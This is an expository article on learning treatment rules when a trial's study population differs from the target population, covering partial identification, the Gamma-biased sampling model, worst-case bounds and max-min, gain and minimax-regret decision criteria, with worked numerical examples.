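# Learning treatment rules when the study population differs from the target population

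## Treatment rules and the gap between study and target populations

A treatment rule is a function that takes what a decision maker knows about a person, such as age, income or test results, and returns a decision to treat or not to treat. Doctors need such rules to decide whom to refer for a risky operation, and public agencies need them to decide who gets a place in a training programme. Learning these rules from data is usually called policy learning, and it draws on statistics, econometrics and computer science. Policy learning uses data to choose who gets a treatment, whereas older work only estimated the size of the treatment's effect. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) credits a 2004 paper by the economist Charles Manski with making the subject popular in econometrics.

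Researchers usually learn a treatment rule from one group of people and apply it to another. The people whose characteristics and outcomes the study records form the study population, P, and those to whom the rule will apply form the target population, Q. If the two populations differ in ways that matter for the treatment, the best rule for P can do harm in Q. This can happen even when the study was large and flawlessly run, and researchers cannot tell from the study data alone whether it has happened. Robust treatment rules are meant to guarantee some level of performance in Q despite such differences.

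### Potential outcomes and the naive rule

Suppose a clinic is considering a drug for depression and measures success by a recovery score between 0 and 1. Each patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the score with the drug, and Y(0), the score without it. The drug's effect on that patient is the difference between them, which nobody can observe, because a patient either takes the drug or does not. The statistician Paul Holland called this "the fundamental problem of causal inference", as Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) note in *Challenges in Statistics*.

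A randomised trial solves the problem for averages. Researchers decide by chance who receives the drug, so treated and untreated participants do not differ systematically, and the difference between their mean scores estimates the mean effect. The same comparison among participants with the same covariates, the characteristics recorded before treatment, estimates the conditional treatment effect τ(x), which is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) among participants with covariates x. Researchers still cannot observe how the two outcomes pair up within one person. The mean effect does not depend on this pairing, so a mean effect of zero could come from a drug that does nothing, or from one that helps half of the patients and harms the other half as much.

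In this example, age is the clinic's only covariate. In the trial, 80 percent of participants are under 50 and 20 percent are older. The average outcome without the drug is 0.40 in both groups. With the drug, it is 0.50 in the younger group and 0.30 in the older group, so the conditional effects are +0.10 and −0.10.

The usual objective in policy learning is the highest mean outcome in the study population. To see which rule achieves it, write π(x) = 1 if the rule treats people with covariates x and π(x) = 0 if it does not. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, express the gain over treating no one as

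V(π) = E[π(X) τ(X)],

where E is the average over the study population. Each covariate group adds its own term to that average, and the term does not depend on what the rule does with any other group. The sum is therefore largest when the rule treats every group with a positive effect and no group with a negative one. At an effect of exactly zero the choice makes no difference. The result is the naive rule: treat whenever τ(x) ≥ 0. At the clinic it treats the younger patients only, for a gain of 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, against 0.06 from treating everyone.

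The derivation holds only if the rule can treat each group separately. If there is a budget, or the rule must be simple enough for a paramedic to apply, the best rule may not match the sign of τ(x). The outcome must also include everything that matters to the decision. Athey and Wager let Y be benefit minus cost, so an expensive drug with a small benefit can have a negative effect on Y.

### Internal and external validity

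The rule is naive because, as Lei, Sahoo and Wager (2023) point out in *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, the standard methods implicitly assume that the target population is the same as the study population.

The terms internal and external validity come from the psychologist Donald Campbell. A study has internal validity if its findings are credible for the study population, and external validity if they carry over to the population of interest. Campbell ranked internal validity first. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, objects that people have used this ranking to argue for experiments regardless of the study population, even though an ideal randomised experiment has no inherent advantage in external validity. Randomisation determines which participants get the treatment but does not affect who participates.

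Thalidomide, which Cinelli and colleagues cite, is the textbook case of a gap between study and target populations. Doctors had prescribed the drug as a sleep aid, and it caused birth defects once pregnant women took it. More often, the gap comes from self-selection. Antidepressant trials rely on volunteers, as Lei and colleagues note, and their results may not hold for people who would never volunteer. In *Learning from a Biased Sample*, Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022) give the example of a vocational training programme that Attanasio and colleagues evaluated in 2011. The trial was randomised, but only among people who had applied. Applicants are probably keener to find work than non-applicants, and this may well change the effect of the training.

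Entry criteria narrow the study population further. *The generalizability of psychotherapy efficacy trials in major depressive disorder* reports that only 12 to 34 percent of patients treated for major depression in routine outpatient care were eligible for an antidepressant trial. It is less clear how much this matters. Some studies found that eligible patients did better than ineligible ones, but its researchers' own work linked better outcomes only to the exclusion of minor depression. *Real-world effects of antidepressants for depressive disorder in primary care* also found mixed results. Citalopram and sertraline performed similarly in trials and everyday practice, but amitriptyline, mirtazapine and venlafaxine looked far better in trials. The patients in everyday practice were not randomised, so part of that discrepancy may reflect a flaw in the comparison rather than in the trials.

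According to Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, differences between study participants and the target population bias the estimated average treatment effect only when the chance of enrolment and the treatment effect both vary between people and are correlated. If a drug helped everyone equally, a trial full of eager volunteers would still estimate its average effect correctly. When this bias does occur, it can exceed the internal bias of an observational study.

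### What weighting repairs and what it leaves

Suppose 40 percent of the clinic's patients are under 50 and 60 percent are over, making them older than the trial's participants. Because age is a measured covariate, covariate weights can correct for this gap. The weight is the ratio of the target share to the study share (or of the densities, for continuous covariates), which gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a younger participant and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for an older one. Weighting lowers the mean effect of the drug from +0.06 to 0.4 × 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.10 = −0.02. A clinic that had to treat all its patients alike would adopt the drug based on the unweighted average but reject it based on the weighted one. The naive rule stays the same, because the weights change the size of each group but not the effect within it. However, the rule's predicted mean score falls from 0.48 to 0.44.

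Degtiar and Rose set out what this correction requires. Every kind of person in the target population must have some chance of being in the study. A cancer trial without any African American participants fails that condition, and weighting cannot make up for their absence. The weights also depend on reliable information about the target population, and *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) warns that estimates remain sensitive to extreme weights. An analyst can check both points by looking at the covariates. The remaining requirement is that people with the same covariates have the same distribution of potential outcomes inside and outside the study, but looking at the covariates cannot show whether this holds.

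Suppose the drug has harsh side effects, and younger patients benefit only if someone at home helps them through the first weeks. The drug raises their score from 0.40 to 0.70 if they have this help and lowers it to 0.20 if they don't. Nobody recorded who had help. Volunteers tend to be well supported, and 60 percent of the younger participants had help, so their mean score on the drug was 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.50, as the trial found. Only 30 percent of the clinic's younger patients have help, so their mean score on the drug would be 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.35, which is 0.05 lower than without the drug. We assume the clinic's older patients respond just as the older participants did.

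| Rule | Mean score in the study | Forecast for the clinic after weighting | Actual mean score at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Treat everyone | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Naive rule (treat the younger group) | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The weighted forecast puts the naive rule first. In fact it leaves the clinic's patients worse off than no drug at all.

A neighbouring clinic could have the same mix of ages, but with 60 percent of its younger patients having help. Its analyst would have the same trial data, compute the same weights and arrive at the same rule, which would be right for that clinic. An analyst could not use the trial data and the patients' ages to tell the two clinics apart.

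Sahoo (2023), in a talk also titled *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, calls selection ignorable if it depends only on observed attributes and non-ignorable if it also depends on unobserved ones. The classification therefore depends on which attributes were recorded. If both the trial and the clinic recorded help at home, it would become another covariate, and weighting could account for it. Outcomes for patients with the same covariates can also change without any selection, for example when the standard of care improves after the trial ends.

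The best way to avoid a gap between the study and target populations is to draw participants at random from the target population and then randomise the treatment among them, but Degtiar and Rose concede that this is usually infeasible.

### Partial identification

The clinic can still rule out some values of the mean outcome. This is an example of partial identification, in which data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a set of possible values but do not determine it exactly, however large the sample.

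Manski's basic case is a survey with missing answers. Suppose researchers draw a random sample and outcomes lie between 0 and 1. They observe 80 percent of the outcomes, with a mean of 0.60, and the other 20 percent are missing. The population mean is then

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × m,

where m is the mean of the missing outcomes. With no knowledge of why they are missing, m could be anything from 0 to 1, so the population mean lies somewhere between 0.48 and 0.68. The width of that interval, 0.2, equals the missing share. A sample ten times as large would bring ten times as many missing outcomes. It would pin down the two ends more precisely and leave the distance between them unchanged.

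The same problem arises in other kinds of study. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) uses microcredit experiments from six countries to predict the effect of lending in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Six countries provide at most five independent comparisons, but the model has nine terms for features such as interest rates and loan sizes. Enrolling more households in each country would make each country's average more precise but would not add any comparisons.

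Researchers often reduce the interval to a single value by assuming that outcomes are missing at random, which sets m to 0.60 in the survey. Covariate weighting requires the same kind of assumption, that people outside the study respond like participants with equal covariates. Stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

Making no assumptions also has a drawback, because the resulting bounds can be wide. If trial participants made up a fifth of the target population and nothing tied the other four fifths to them, the mean score on the drug would lie in an interval 0.8 wide. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that assumption-free bounds on an average effect often include zero, and such bounds do not settle whether to treat. Most of the useful work relies on intermediate assumptions. Lei and colleagues,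 for instance, adopt the Gamma-biased sampling model, which limits how much unmeasured factors can affect selection but places no limit on measured covariates.

Even a fairly narrow interval does not pick a treatment. As Boyarsky and colleagues observe, a decision also needs a welfare criterion and a stance toward ambiguity. Someone who has to write a rule for a target population can take the task in this order:

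1. Define the target population, compare its covariates with those of the study, and weight where an average over the target matters.
2. State a limit on how far unmeasured attributes may have influenced selection, and derive the worst target population that the limit allows.
3. Choose what the rule should guarantee there: a high mean outcome, an improvement over a baseline rule, or a small shortfall from the best possible rule.
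4. Check that the study data suffice to compute the guarantee, given that no participant reveals both potential outcomes.
5. Estimate the rule, preferably under several limits on selection bias.
6. Decide which limit is plausible, and consider whether the target might differ in ways that such a limit describes badly.
7. Allow for sampling error if the study is small.
8. Test the rule on people who differ from the study population before relying on it.

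## Setting a limit on selection bias and finding the worst target population

The clinic's analyst cannot learn from the trial data how many of the clinic's patients have help at home. But the analyst may be able to defend a weaker claim, that among people of the same age, unmeasured attributes changed the chance of joining the trial by no more than some factor, Gamma (Γ). Once the analyst sets Γ, the trial data determine how low the mean score with the drug and the mean score without it could each fall in any target population Γ allows.

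### The Gamma-biased sampling model

Each person in the target population has a selection indicator S, which equals 1 if the person is in the study and 0 otherwise. The study population is the part of the target population with S = 1. Selection may be the person's own choice, as with volunteers, or someone else's. For example, Lei and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis of the American educational programme Reading First, in which Bell and co-authors found that a non-random choice of sites would have led to lower estimates of the programme's impact than a representative choice.

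The model compares two chances of selection. One is the chance for people with covariates x and potential outcomes y₀ and y₁. The other is the average chance for everyone with covariates x. The target population can generate the study population under Γ-biased sampling if

1/Γ ≤ Pr[S = 1 | X = x, Y(0) = y₀, Y(1) = y₁] / Pr[S = 1 | X = x] ≤ Γ

for all x, y₀ and y₁. With Γ = 1.5, nobody's chance of ending up in the study was more than one and a half times the average among people with the same covariates, or less than two thirds of it. If 6 percent of people under 50 joined on average, individual chances ran from 4 to 9 percent. With Γ = 1, everyone with the same covariates had the same chance, and covariate weights correct the whole difference between the two populations.

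The condition refers to potential outcomes, so the analyst does not have to list help at home, motivation or other unmeasured attributes that might drive selection. Such an attribute distorts the results only if people who have it also have different outcomes. If the limit holds for people who share covariates, outcomes and unmeasured attributes, it also holds after averaging over those attributes.

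In the clinic example, 60 percent of the younger trial participants had help at home, compared with 30 percent of the clinic's younger patients. Supported patients were therefore selected into the trial at twice the average rate for their age. Unsupported patients made up 40 percent of the younger participants and 70 percent of the clinic's younger patients, so their rate was 0.57 times the average. A Γ of 2 allows both rates. For the neighbouring clinic, where 60 percent of younger patients have help, Γ = 1 is enough. The participants need not have come from either clinic, because the definition only requires that selection within the limit could have produced the trial's participants from the clinic's patients.

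### Where the model came from

The model began as a way to estimate a population mean from a sample with unknown selection probabilities. Aronow and Lee (2013), in *Interval estimation of population means*, assumed that every probability lay in an interval chosen by the analyst. They found the highest and lowest possible values of the Hájek estimator, a mean that weights each person by the inverse of their chance of selection. They applied the method to needles collected by a syringe tracking and testing programme in New Haven, Connecticut. The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights, so only the ratio between probabilities matters. An interval from 5 to 10 percent therefore gives the same bounds as one from 10 to 20 percent.

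Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2018), in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*, tightened these bounds by making assumptions about the shape of the outcome distribution, such as symmetry. They too, in effect, set a ceiling γ on the ratio of the largest selection probability to the smallest.

A limit on γ and a limit on Γ are similar but not interchangeable. If every chance lies within a factor Γ of the average, the largest can be at most Γ² times the smallest, so Γ = 3 implies a γ of at most 9. But γ = 9 does not imply a Γ of at most 3. If nearly everyone has the low chance, the average is close to it, and the few people with the high chance have almost nine times the average. For a normally distributed outcome the difference hardly matters, since the mean can move by up to 0.86 standard deviations with γ = 9 and 0.85 with Γ = 3.

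Neither of these models had covariates, so Γ had to cover selection on both measured and unmeasured attributes. At the clinic, people over 50 are 60 percent of patients but only 20 percent of trial participants. Their chance of selection was a third of the overall average, so Γ would have to be at least 3 to account for age alone, before allowing for any selection on help at home.

Sahoo and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each person only with others who have the same covariates. One of their examples is a set of online surveys, examined by Bradley and co-authors in 2021, that overestimated vaccine uptake. In one survey, people without a college education were under-represented by at least twenty percentage points, which researchers can correct for because they recorded education. People who distrust health authorities were probably under-represented too, but nobody recorded distrust.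 Γ has to cover only the under-representation that remains after adjusting for recorded traits such as education.

Sahoo and colleagues predicted a single outcome, which Lei and colleagues replaced with the pair of potential outcomes that a treatment rule requires. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) applies bounded selection probabilities outside decision rules, to estimates such as a population mean, and reduces the search for the most extreme estimate to a finite optimisation problem.

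### From chances of selection to a density ratio

Analysts do not observe anyone's chance of selection, but they do observe outcomes. Bayes' rule connects the two. Take people with covariates x, and let q(y) be the density of an outcome in the target population and p(y) its density in the study. The study consists of the people who were selected, so

p(y) = q(y) × Pr[S = 1 | x, y] / Pr[S = 1 | x].

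Rearranging gives

q(y) / p(y) = Pr[S = 1 | x] / Pr[S = 1 | x, y].

The right-hand side is the inverse of the ratio in the definition. If that ratio lies between 1/Γ and Γ, so does its inverse. For example, people who joined at 1.5 times the average rate are two thirds as common in the target population as in the study. So if Γ = 1.5 and 10 percent of younger participants had an outcome, between 6.7 and 15 percent of younger people in the target population could have it.

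Sahoo and colleagues also prove the converse. If a target population's density ratio stays between 1/Γ and Γ, some selection process within the limit reproduces the study population exactly. In this process, each person's chance of selection is proportional to the joint density of covariates and outcome in the study divided by that in the target population, scaled so that no chance exceeds 1. The scaling is possible only if the ratio of study to target density of the covariates has a finite upper bound. As with covariate weighting, every covariate group in the target population must also occur in the study.

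With two potential outcomes, the limit applies to the density of the pair. Lei and colleagues show that it then applies to each outcome separately, because the chance of selection given Y(1) is an average of the chances given both outcomes. So for the mean outcome of one treatment arm, the robustness set contains the target populations obtained by reweighting the study population's outcomes within each covariate group by factors between 1/Γ and Γ.

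### What the limit leaves free and what it rules out

Selection on measured covariates can be arbitrarily strong, as long as no group is left out. A trial could recruit people under 50 at a hundred times the rate of older people without increasing Γ. The pattern of unmeasured selection can also differ between covariate groups. For example, the trial may have attracted younger people who do well on the drug and older people who do badly on it.

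The density ratio does not depend on why the populations differ, so the limit also covers a change over time, such as a better standard of care, if the ratio stays between 1/Γ and Γ.

No finite Γ allows for an outcome that occurs in the target population but never in the study, because the density ratio would be infinite. For example, if a trial of thalidomide as a sleep aid recorded no birth defects, no finite Γ would have allowed for that risk. The limit also allows only a small absolute increase in rare harms. If a side effect affected 1 in 1,000 participants, then with Γ = 1.5 it can affect at most 1.5 in 1,000 people with the same covariates in the target population.

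A uniform shift is another exception. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution and everyone in the target population does slightly worse than a comparable participant. The density ratio then grows without limit in the lower tail, so this target population falls outside the robustness set for every Γ. Its mean can still lie within the model's bounds, which allow the mean to move much further than this.

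An analyst who knows what share of the target population took part in the study can sometimes tighten the limit. If trial participants made up 80 percent of the clinic's younger patients, every outcome would be at least 0.8 times as common in that group as in the trial, even though Γ = 2 would allow a factor as low as 0.5.

### The worst target population

For one covariate group and one treatment arm, such as younger patients on the drug, we find the worst target population by choosing a weight w(y) for each outcome to make the weighted mean as low as possible. Each weight must lie between 1/Γ and Γ, and the weights must average 1 over the study population because the target population's shares must sum to 1.

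In the worst case, every outcome below some cut-off has weight Γ, and every outcome above it has weight 1/Γ. To see why, suppose some low outcome has a weight below Γ while some higher outcome has a weight above 1/Γ. Moving a little weight from the higher outcome to the lower one reduces the mean outcome and keeps the average weight at 1, so the original weights cannot be the worst case.

The requirement that the weights average 1 fixes the cut-off. If a is the share of study outcomes below it, then

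aΓ + (1 − a)/Γ = 1, which gives a = 1/(Γ + 1).

With Γ = 2, the lowest third of study outcomes gets double weight and makes up two thirds of the worst target population. With Γ = 3, the lowest quarter gets triple weight and makes up three quarters of that population.

Now let m be the study mean and L the lower tail mean, the mean of the lowest 1/(Γ + 1) share of outcomes. The outcomes below the cut-off contribute Γ × aL to the worst-case mean, and the rest contribute (m − aL)/Γ. Adding the two gives

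lower bound = m/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ) L.

The best case swaps the weights, so that the highest outcomes get Γ. With U for the upper tail mean,

upper bound = m/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ) U.

At Γ = 1, both bounds equal the study mean. As Γ grows, the lower bound falls towards the lowest outcome in the study. For a single arm, the bounds are sharp, meaning some permitted target population attains each one. No method could therefore narrow them without further assumptions.

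Suppose every supported younger patient on the drug scores 0.70 and every unsupported one scores 0.20. The study mean is 0.50. With Γ = 2, the lowest third consists entirely of unsupported patients, so L is 0.20 and the lower bound is 0.50/2 + 0.20/2 = 0.35. This equals the actual mean score of the clinic's younger patients on the drug, so the clinic, with 30 percent support, is the worst target population that Γ = 2 allows for this arm. If everyone scores 0.40 without the drug, both bounds for the untreated arm are 0.40 at any Γ, because reweighting identical scores doesn't change their mean.

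The limit applies within each covariate group, so the analyst can find the worst case for each group separately and then average over the target population's covariates. The naive rule treats only the younger patients, who make up 40 percent of the clinic. Its lowest possible mean score is 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.38, compared with the 0.44 estimated by weighting for age. This calculation uses only one arm per group. Whether both arms of the same group can reach their worst cases at the same time depends on how the two potential outcomes are related.

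The worst target population often looks odd. If study outcomes follow a smooth bell curve, the density in the worst case drops at the cut-off by a factor of Γ², or four when Γ = 2. It is hard to think of a real process that would select people just below a cut-off at a different rate from people just above it. The shape assumptions of Miratrix and colleagues exclude some of the populations that such step-shaped weights produce. Without such an assumption, the bounds are best read as a guarantee, and the mean in a typical target population will usually lie well inside them.

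### Two success rates and a bell curve

Consider a trial with a yes-or-no outcome in which all participants have the same covariates, and 38 percent of treated and 30 percent of untreated participants succeed. Let Γ be 1.2, which puts the cut-off at 1/2.2, or about 45 percent. Because 62 percent of treated participants fail, the lowest 45 percent of their outcomes are all failures, and the lower tail mean is zero. The lower bound is therefore 0.38/1.2 = 0.317.

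For the upper bound, the highest 45 percent contains all the successes and some failures, so the upper tail mean is 0.38/0.4545 = 0.836. The bound is 0.317 + (1 − 1/1.2) × 0.836 = 0.456, which equals 1.2 × 0.38. The same steps for the untreated arm give bounds of 0.25 and 0.36.

| Γ | Share of outcomes with weight Γ | Success rate if treated | Success rate if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.38 | 0.30 |
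| 1.2 | 45% | 0.317 to 0.456 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 0.253 to 0.570 | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.190 to 0.690 | 0.15 to 0.60 |

Even at Γ = 1.2, the intervals for treatment and no treatment overlap, so the trial's advantage of eight percentage points does not show which option has the higher success rate in the target population. The worst-case success rate is still higher with treatment (0.317) than without it (0.25).

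Multiplying or dividing the success rate by Γ does not always give the correct bound. The upper bound is Γ times the success rate as long as successes make up no more than 1/(Γ + 1) of outcomes. With Γ = 2, that limit is one third, and the 38 percent success rate exceeds it. Multiplying by Γ would give 0.76, but the correct upper bound is 0.69 because the weight on failures cannot fall below one half.

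Lei and colleagues prove their results for continuous outcomes, where two people almost never have the same value, but yes-or-no outcomes produce many ties. In this trial the cut-off falls among the failures, so the calculation gives some of them weight 1.2 and others 1/1.2 although their outcomes are identical. This doesn't affect the bounds on a single arm, because giving every failure the average weight, 1.10, produces the same success rate and stays within the limit. With ties, the tail mean must cover exactly the stated share of people, which may require splitting a tied group.

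With a normally distributed outcome, the bounds depend only on Γ and the standard deviation. The lowest third of a normal distribution averages 1.09 standard deviations below the mean. With Γ = 2, the formula halves this distance, so the mean can move 0.545 standard deviations either way. It can move 0.15 standard deviations with Γ = 1.2 and 0.32 with Γ = 1.5. If a symptom scale has a standard deviation of 10 points, then with Γ = 2 the mean under one treatment can be about 5.5 points lower or higher than in the study.

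This calculation uses the standard deviation of the outcome among people with the same covariates, so good covariates reduce the greatest possible shift in the mean even if Γ stays the same. If they explain three quarters of the variance in a normally distributed outcome, they halve both the standard deviation and the greatest possible shift. Good covariates may also justify a smaller Γ, since they leave fewer influences on selection unmeasured.

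### Two conventions for the same tail

The original papers contain two quantiles, 1/(Γ + 1) and Γ/(Γ + 1). Both papers define conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a term from finance, as the mean of the values *above* a quantile, but they rank different quantities.

Sahoo and colleagues rank losses, for which high values are bad. The worst target population gives extra weight to the highest 1/(Γ + 1) share of losses, and that tail starts at the quantile Γ/(Γ + 1). Lei and colleagues rank outcomes, for which low values are bad, and use the quantile 1/(Γ + 1). Their CVaR is therefore the mean of everything except the worst tail. They write the lower bound as

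Γm − (Γ − 1) × CVaR.

This equals the formula above. The study mean m is a weighted average of the lower tail mean L, with weight 1/(Γ + 1), and Lei and colleagues' CVaR, with weight Γ/(Γ + 1). Solving for CVaR and substituting gives m/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ)L. The table applies all three versions to the treated arm at Γ = 1.2.

| Version | Mean over which people | Calculation | Worst success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
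| Lower tail mean | Lowest 45% of outcomes: 0 | 0.38/1.2 + 0.167 × 0 | 0.317 |
| Lei and colleagues | Highest 55% of outcomes: 0.697 | 1.2 × 0.38 − 0.2 × 0.697 | 0.317 |
| Sahoo and colleagues, with failure as the loss | Highest 45% of losses: 1 | 1 − (0.62/1.2 + 0.167 × 1) | 0.317 |

Both papers mistakenly swap the two weights in the equation that determines the quantile, so solving it as printed gives the other paper's quantile. The quantiles that the papers state and use afterwards are correct.

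### Tan's marginal sensitivity model

Very similar mathematics already existed for bias in who receives a treatment. In an observational study, doctors may give a drug to patients whom they expect to do well, for reasons they don't record. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, puts a limit on this bias. As *A General Approach to Relaxing Unconfoundedness* (2025) defines the model, the odds of treatment given covariates and a potential outcome, divided by the odds given covariates alone, must lie between 1/Λ and Λ. If Λ = 1, treatment is independent of the potential outcome given the covariates.

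Bayes' rule also leads to a density ratio in sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) limits the ratio of a potential outcome's density among people who got the other treatment to its density among people who got the treatment in question. The untreated correspond to the target population and the treated to the study population. The worst case again gives extra weight to one tail of the outcomes, and *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) expresses the sharp bounds through CVaR. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) extends such bounds to survival outcomes, where they also reduce to the ordinary mean when the sensitivity parameter is 1.

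The two models can therefore give different bounds for the same numbers. Suppose half of the people in an observational study took a drug, 38 percent of those who took it succeeded, and Λ is 1.2. The success rate that the untreated half would have had on the drug lies between 0.317 and 0.456, as in the trial example. Averaging these bounds with the treated half's known rate of 0.38 gives a success rate on the drug between 0.348 and 0.418 for the whole study population. This interval is half as wide as the one for a new target population at Γ = 1.2.

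Tan's model limits the odds of treatment because it compares the treated with the untreated, while Γ-biased sampling limits the probability of selection because it compares the selected with everyone, selected or not. The two limits are nearly the same when probabilities are small. If the average probability is 5 percent, a factor of 1.5 on the probability allows 3.3 to 7.5 percent, and the same factor on the odds allows 3.4 to 7.3 percent. If the average is 50 percent, the ranges are 33 to 75 percent and 40 to 60 percent, respectively.

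Another family of models, named after the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, limits how much the treatment odds can differ between two people with the same covariates. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (2026) shows that a limit of Λ in Tan's model implies a limit of Λ² between any two such people, but the two limits are not equivalent, much as with Γ and γ. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) places a similar limit on the odds that someone is a complier, a person who takes a treatment if and only if assigned to it.

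Random assignment makes Λ equal to 1 but does not affect Γ. An analyst applying the results of an observational study to a new population may need both limits.

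## Choosing what the rule should guarantee

Once the analyst has set Γ, each group of people with the same covariates has a lowest and highest possible mean outcome in the target population. These bounds are L₁ and U₁ with treatment, and L₀ and U₀ without it. From here on, L and U stand for these bounds rather than for tail means. If the two intervals overlap, neither option is better in every permitted target population, so the decision depends on what the decision-maker wants guaranteed.

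According to Manski, decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an option if another does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. They disagree on how to choose among the remaining options. Manski thinks someone who chooses among these can call the choice reasonable but not optimal.

### Three guarantees

V(π, Q) is the mean outcome of rule π in target population Q, where Q can be any population in the robustness set. Lei and colleagues study three criteria.

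The max-min rule has the highest mean outcome in its own worst target population:

max over π of min over Q of V(π, Q).

The max-min gain rule has the largest guaranteed improvement over a baseline rule π₀, such as current practice:

max over π of min over Q of [V(π, Q) − V(π₀, Q)].

The minimax regret rule compares each rule with the best rule for the population in question. The shortfall is the rule's regret, and the criterion makes the largest possible regret as small as it can be:

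min over π of max over Q of [V(π*, Q) − V(π, Q)],

where π* is whichever rule is best in Q. The word "regret" has a second use in this literature. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, use it for the shortfall from a fixed baseline, so what they call minimax regret is the max-min gain criterion here.

With Γ = 1 and known covariates, the robustness set fixes the mean outcome of every rule. Subtracting the mean of the baseline or the best rule then shifts every candidate by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change and all three criteria give the naive rule. With a larger Γ, the amount subtracted varies across target populations. A population with terrible outcomes for everyone may be the worst case for a rule's mean outcome but harmless for its gain or regret. This is why the baseline affects which rule is chosen in robust policy learning, even though it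 is irrelevant in ordinary policy learning.

### From four bounds to a decision

If the rule can treat each covariate group separately, the analyst can solve the problem one group at a time, as with the naive rule.

Treating the group guarantees a mean of at least L₁, and withholding treatment guarantees a mean of at least L₀. The max-min rule treats the group if L₁ ≥ L₀, regardless of the upper bounds.

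The other two criteria depend on the treatment effect in the target population. Its lowest possible value is L = L₁ − U₀ and its highest is U = U₁ − L₀. Reaching either value requires a single population in which one arm is at its worst while the other is at its best. Lei and colleagues prove that such a population exists, because the trial data do not determine how the two potential outcomes pair up within a person.

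Suppose the baseline leaves the group untreated. Keeping the baseline gives zero gain in every target population, while treating gives a gain equal to the effect, which could be as low as L. The gain rule therefore treats only if L ≥ 0, that is, L₁ ≥ U₀. If the baseline treats everyone, withholding treatment gives a gain equal to minus the effect, which could be as low as −U. The rule then withholds only if U < 0, that is, L₀ > U₁.

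For minimax regret, treating the group is a mistake only if the effect is negative, and the mistake costs at most −L. Withholding is a mistake only if the effect is positive, and costs at most U. When L and U lie on either side of zero, treating has the smaller worst regret if −L ≤ U. Writing out the bounds and rearranging gives

L₁ + U₁ ≥ L₀ + U₀.

The same inequality gives the right answer when the effect's sign is certain, so the rule picks the option whose interval has the higher midpoint. Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, points out that this rule is a special case of economist Leonid Hurwicz's older criterion, which scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes. With two options, equal weights give minimax regret. Putting all the weight on the worst outcome gives max-min.

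In the trial from the previous section, 38 percent of treated and 30 percent of untreated participants succeeded. At Γ = 1.2, the bounds on the two success rates put the effect between −0.043 and 0.206.

| Criterion | Treat if | Values at Γ = 1.2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | L₁ ≥ L₀ | 0.317 and 0.250 | Treat |
| Max-min gain over no treatment | L₁ ≥ U₀ | 0.317 and 0.360 | Withhold |
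| Max-min gain over universal treatment | U₁ ≥ L₀ | 0.456 and 0.250 | Treat |
| Minimax regret | L₁ + U₁ ≥ L₀ + U₀ | 0.773 and 0.610 | Treat |

If the sign of the effect is certain, every criterion gives the same decision, whatever the decision-maker's attitude to uncertainty. For this trial, the lowest possible success rate with treatment is 0.38/Γ and the highest without it is 0.30Γ. These are equal when Γ² = 0.38/0.30, so the effect is certain to be positive only up to a Γ of about 1.13. Above that, an agency that requires a guaranteed gain over no treatment keeps the programme closed, even though the trial found an advantage of eight percentage points.

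With more than two treatments, the regret calculation compares each treatment with its best alternative. In *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules*, Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues (2025) define a treatment's worst-case loss as the highest upper bound among the other treatments minus the treatment's own lower bound. They choose the treatment with the smallest worst-case loss.

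### The same rules as thresholds on the study effect

Lei and colleagues state the three rules differently, in their Theorems 1, 3 and 5. Each rule treats if the conditional effect in the study, τ, reaches a threshold that replaces the naive rule's zero. For max-min, recall that they write an arm's lower bound as Γm − (Γ − 1)C, where m is the study mean and C is their CVaR, the mean of everything except the worst tail. Setting L₁ ≥ L₀ and dividing by Γ gives

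τ ≥ (1 − 1/Γ)(C₁ − C₀).

The right-hand side equals τ − (L₁ − L₀)/Γ. The thresholds for the gain rules have the same form, with L₁ − U₀ in place of L₁ − L₀ when the baseline is no treatment, and U₁ − L₀ when it is universal treatment. The minimax regret threshold is halfway between the two gain thresholds.

This form makes the thresholds easy to order. No lower bound exceeds the upper bound for the same arm, so L₁ − U₀ ≤ L₁ − L₀ ≤ U₁ − L₀. The threshold is therefore highest for a gain over no treatment, lowest for a gain over universal treatment, and in between for max-min. In the trial, the thresholds are 0.116 for a gain over no treatment, 0.024 for max-min, 0.012 for minimax regret and −0.092 for a gain over universal treatment. The study effect of 0.08 exceeds all but the first.

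Neither max-min nor minimax regret always has the lower threshold. The minimax regret threshold is lower whenever the treated arm has the wider interval, as it does here (0.139 against 0.110). Max-min depends only on the lower end of each interval, so a wide interval counts against an option. Minimax regret also depends on the upper end, so the extra width above offsets the extra width below.

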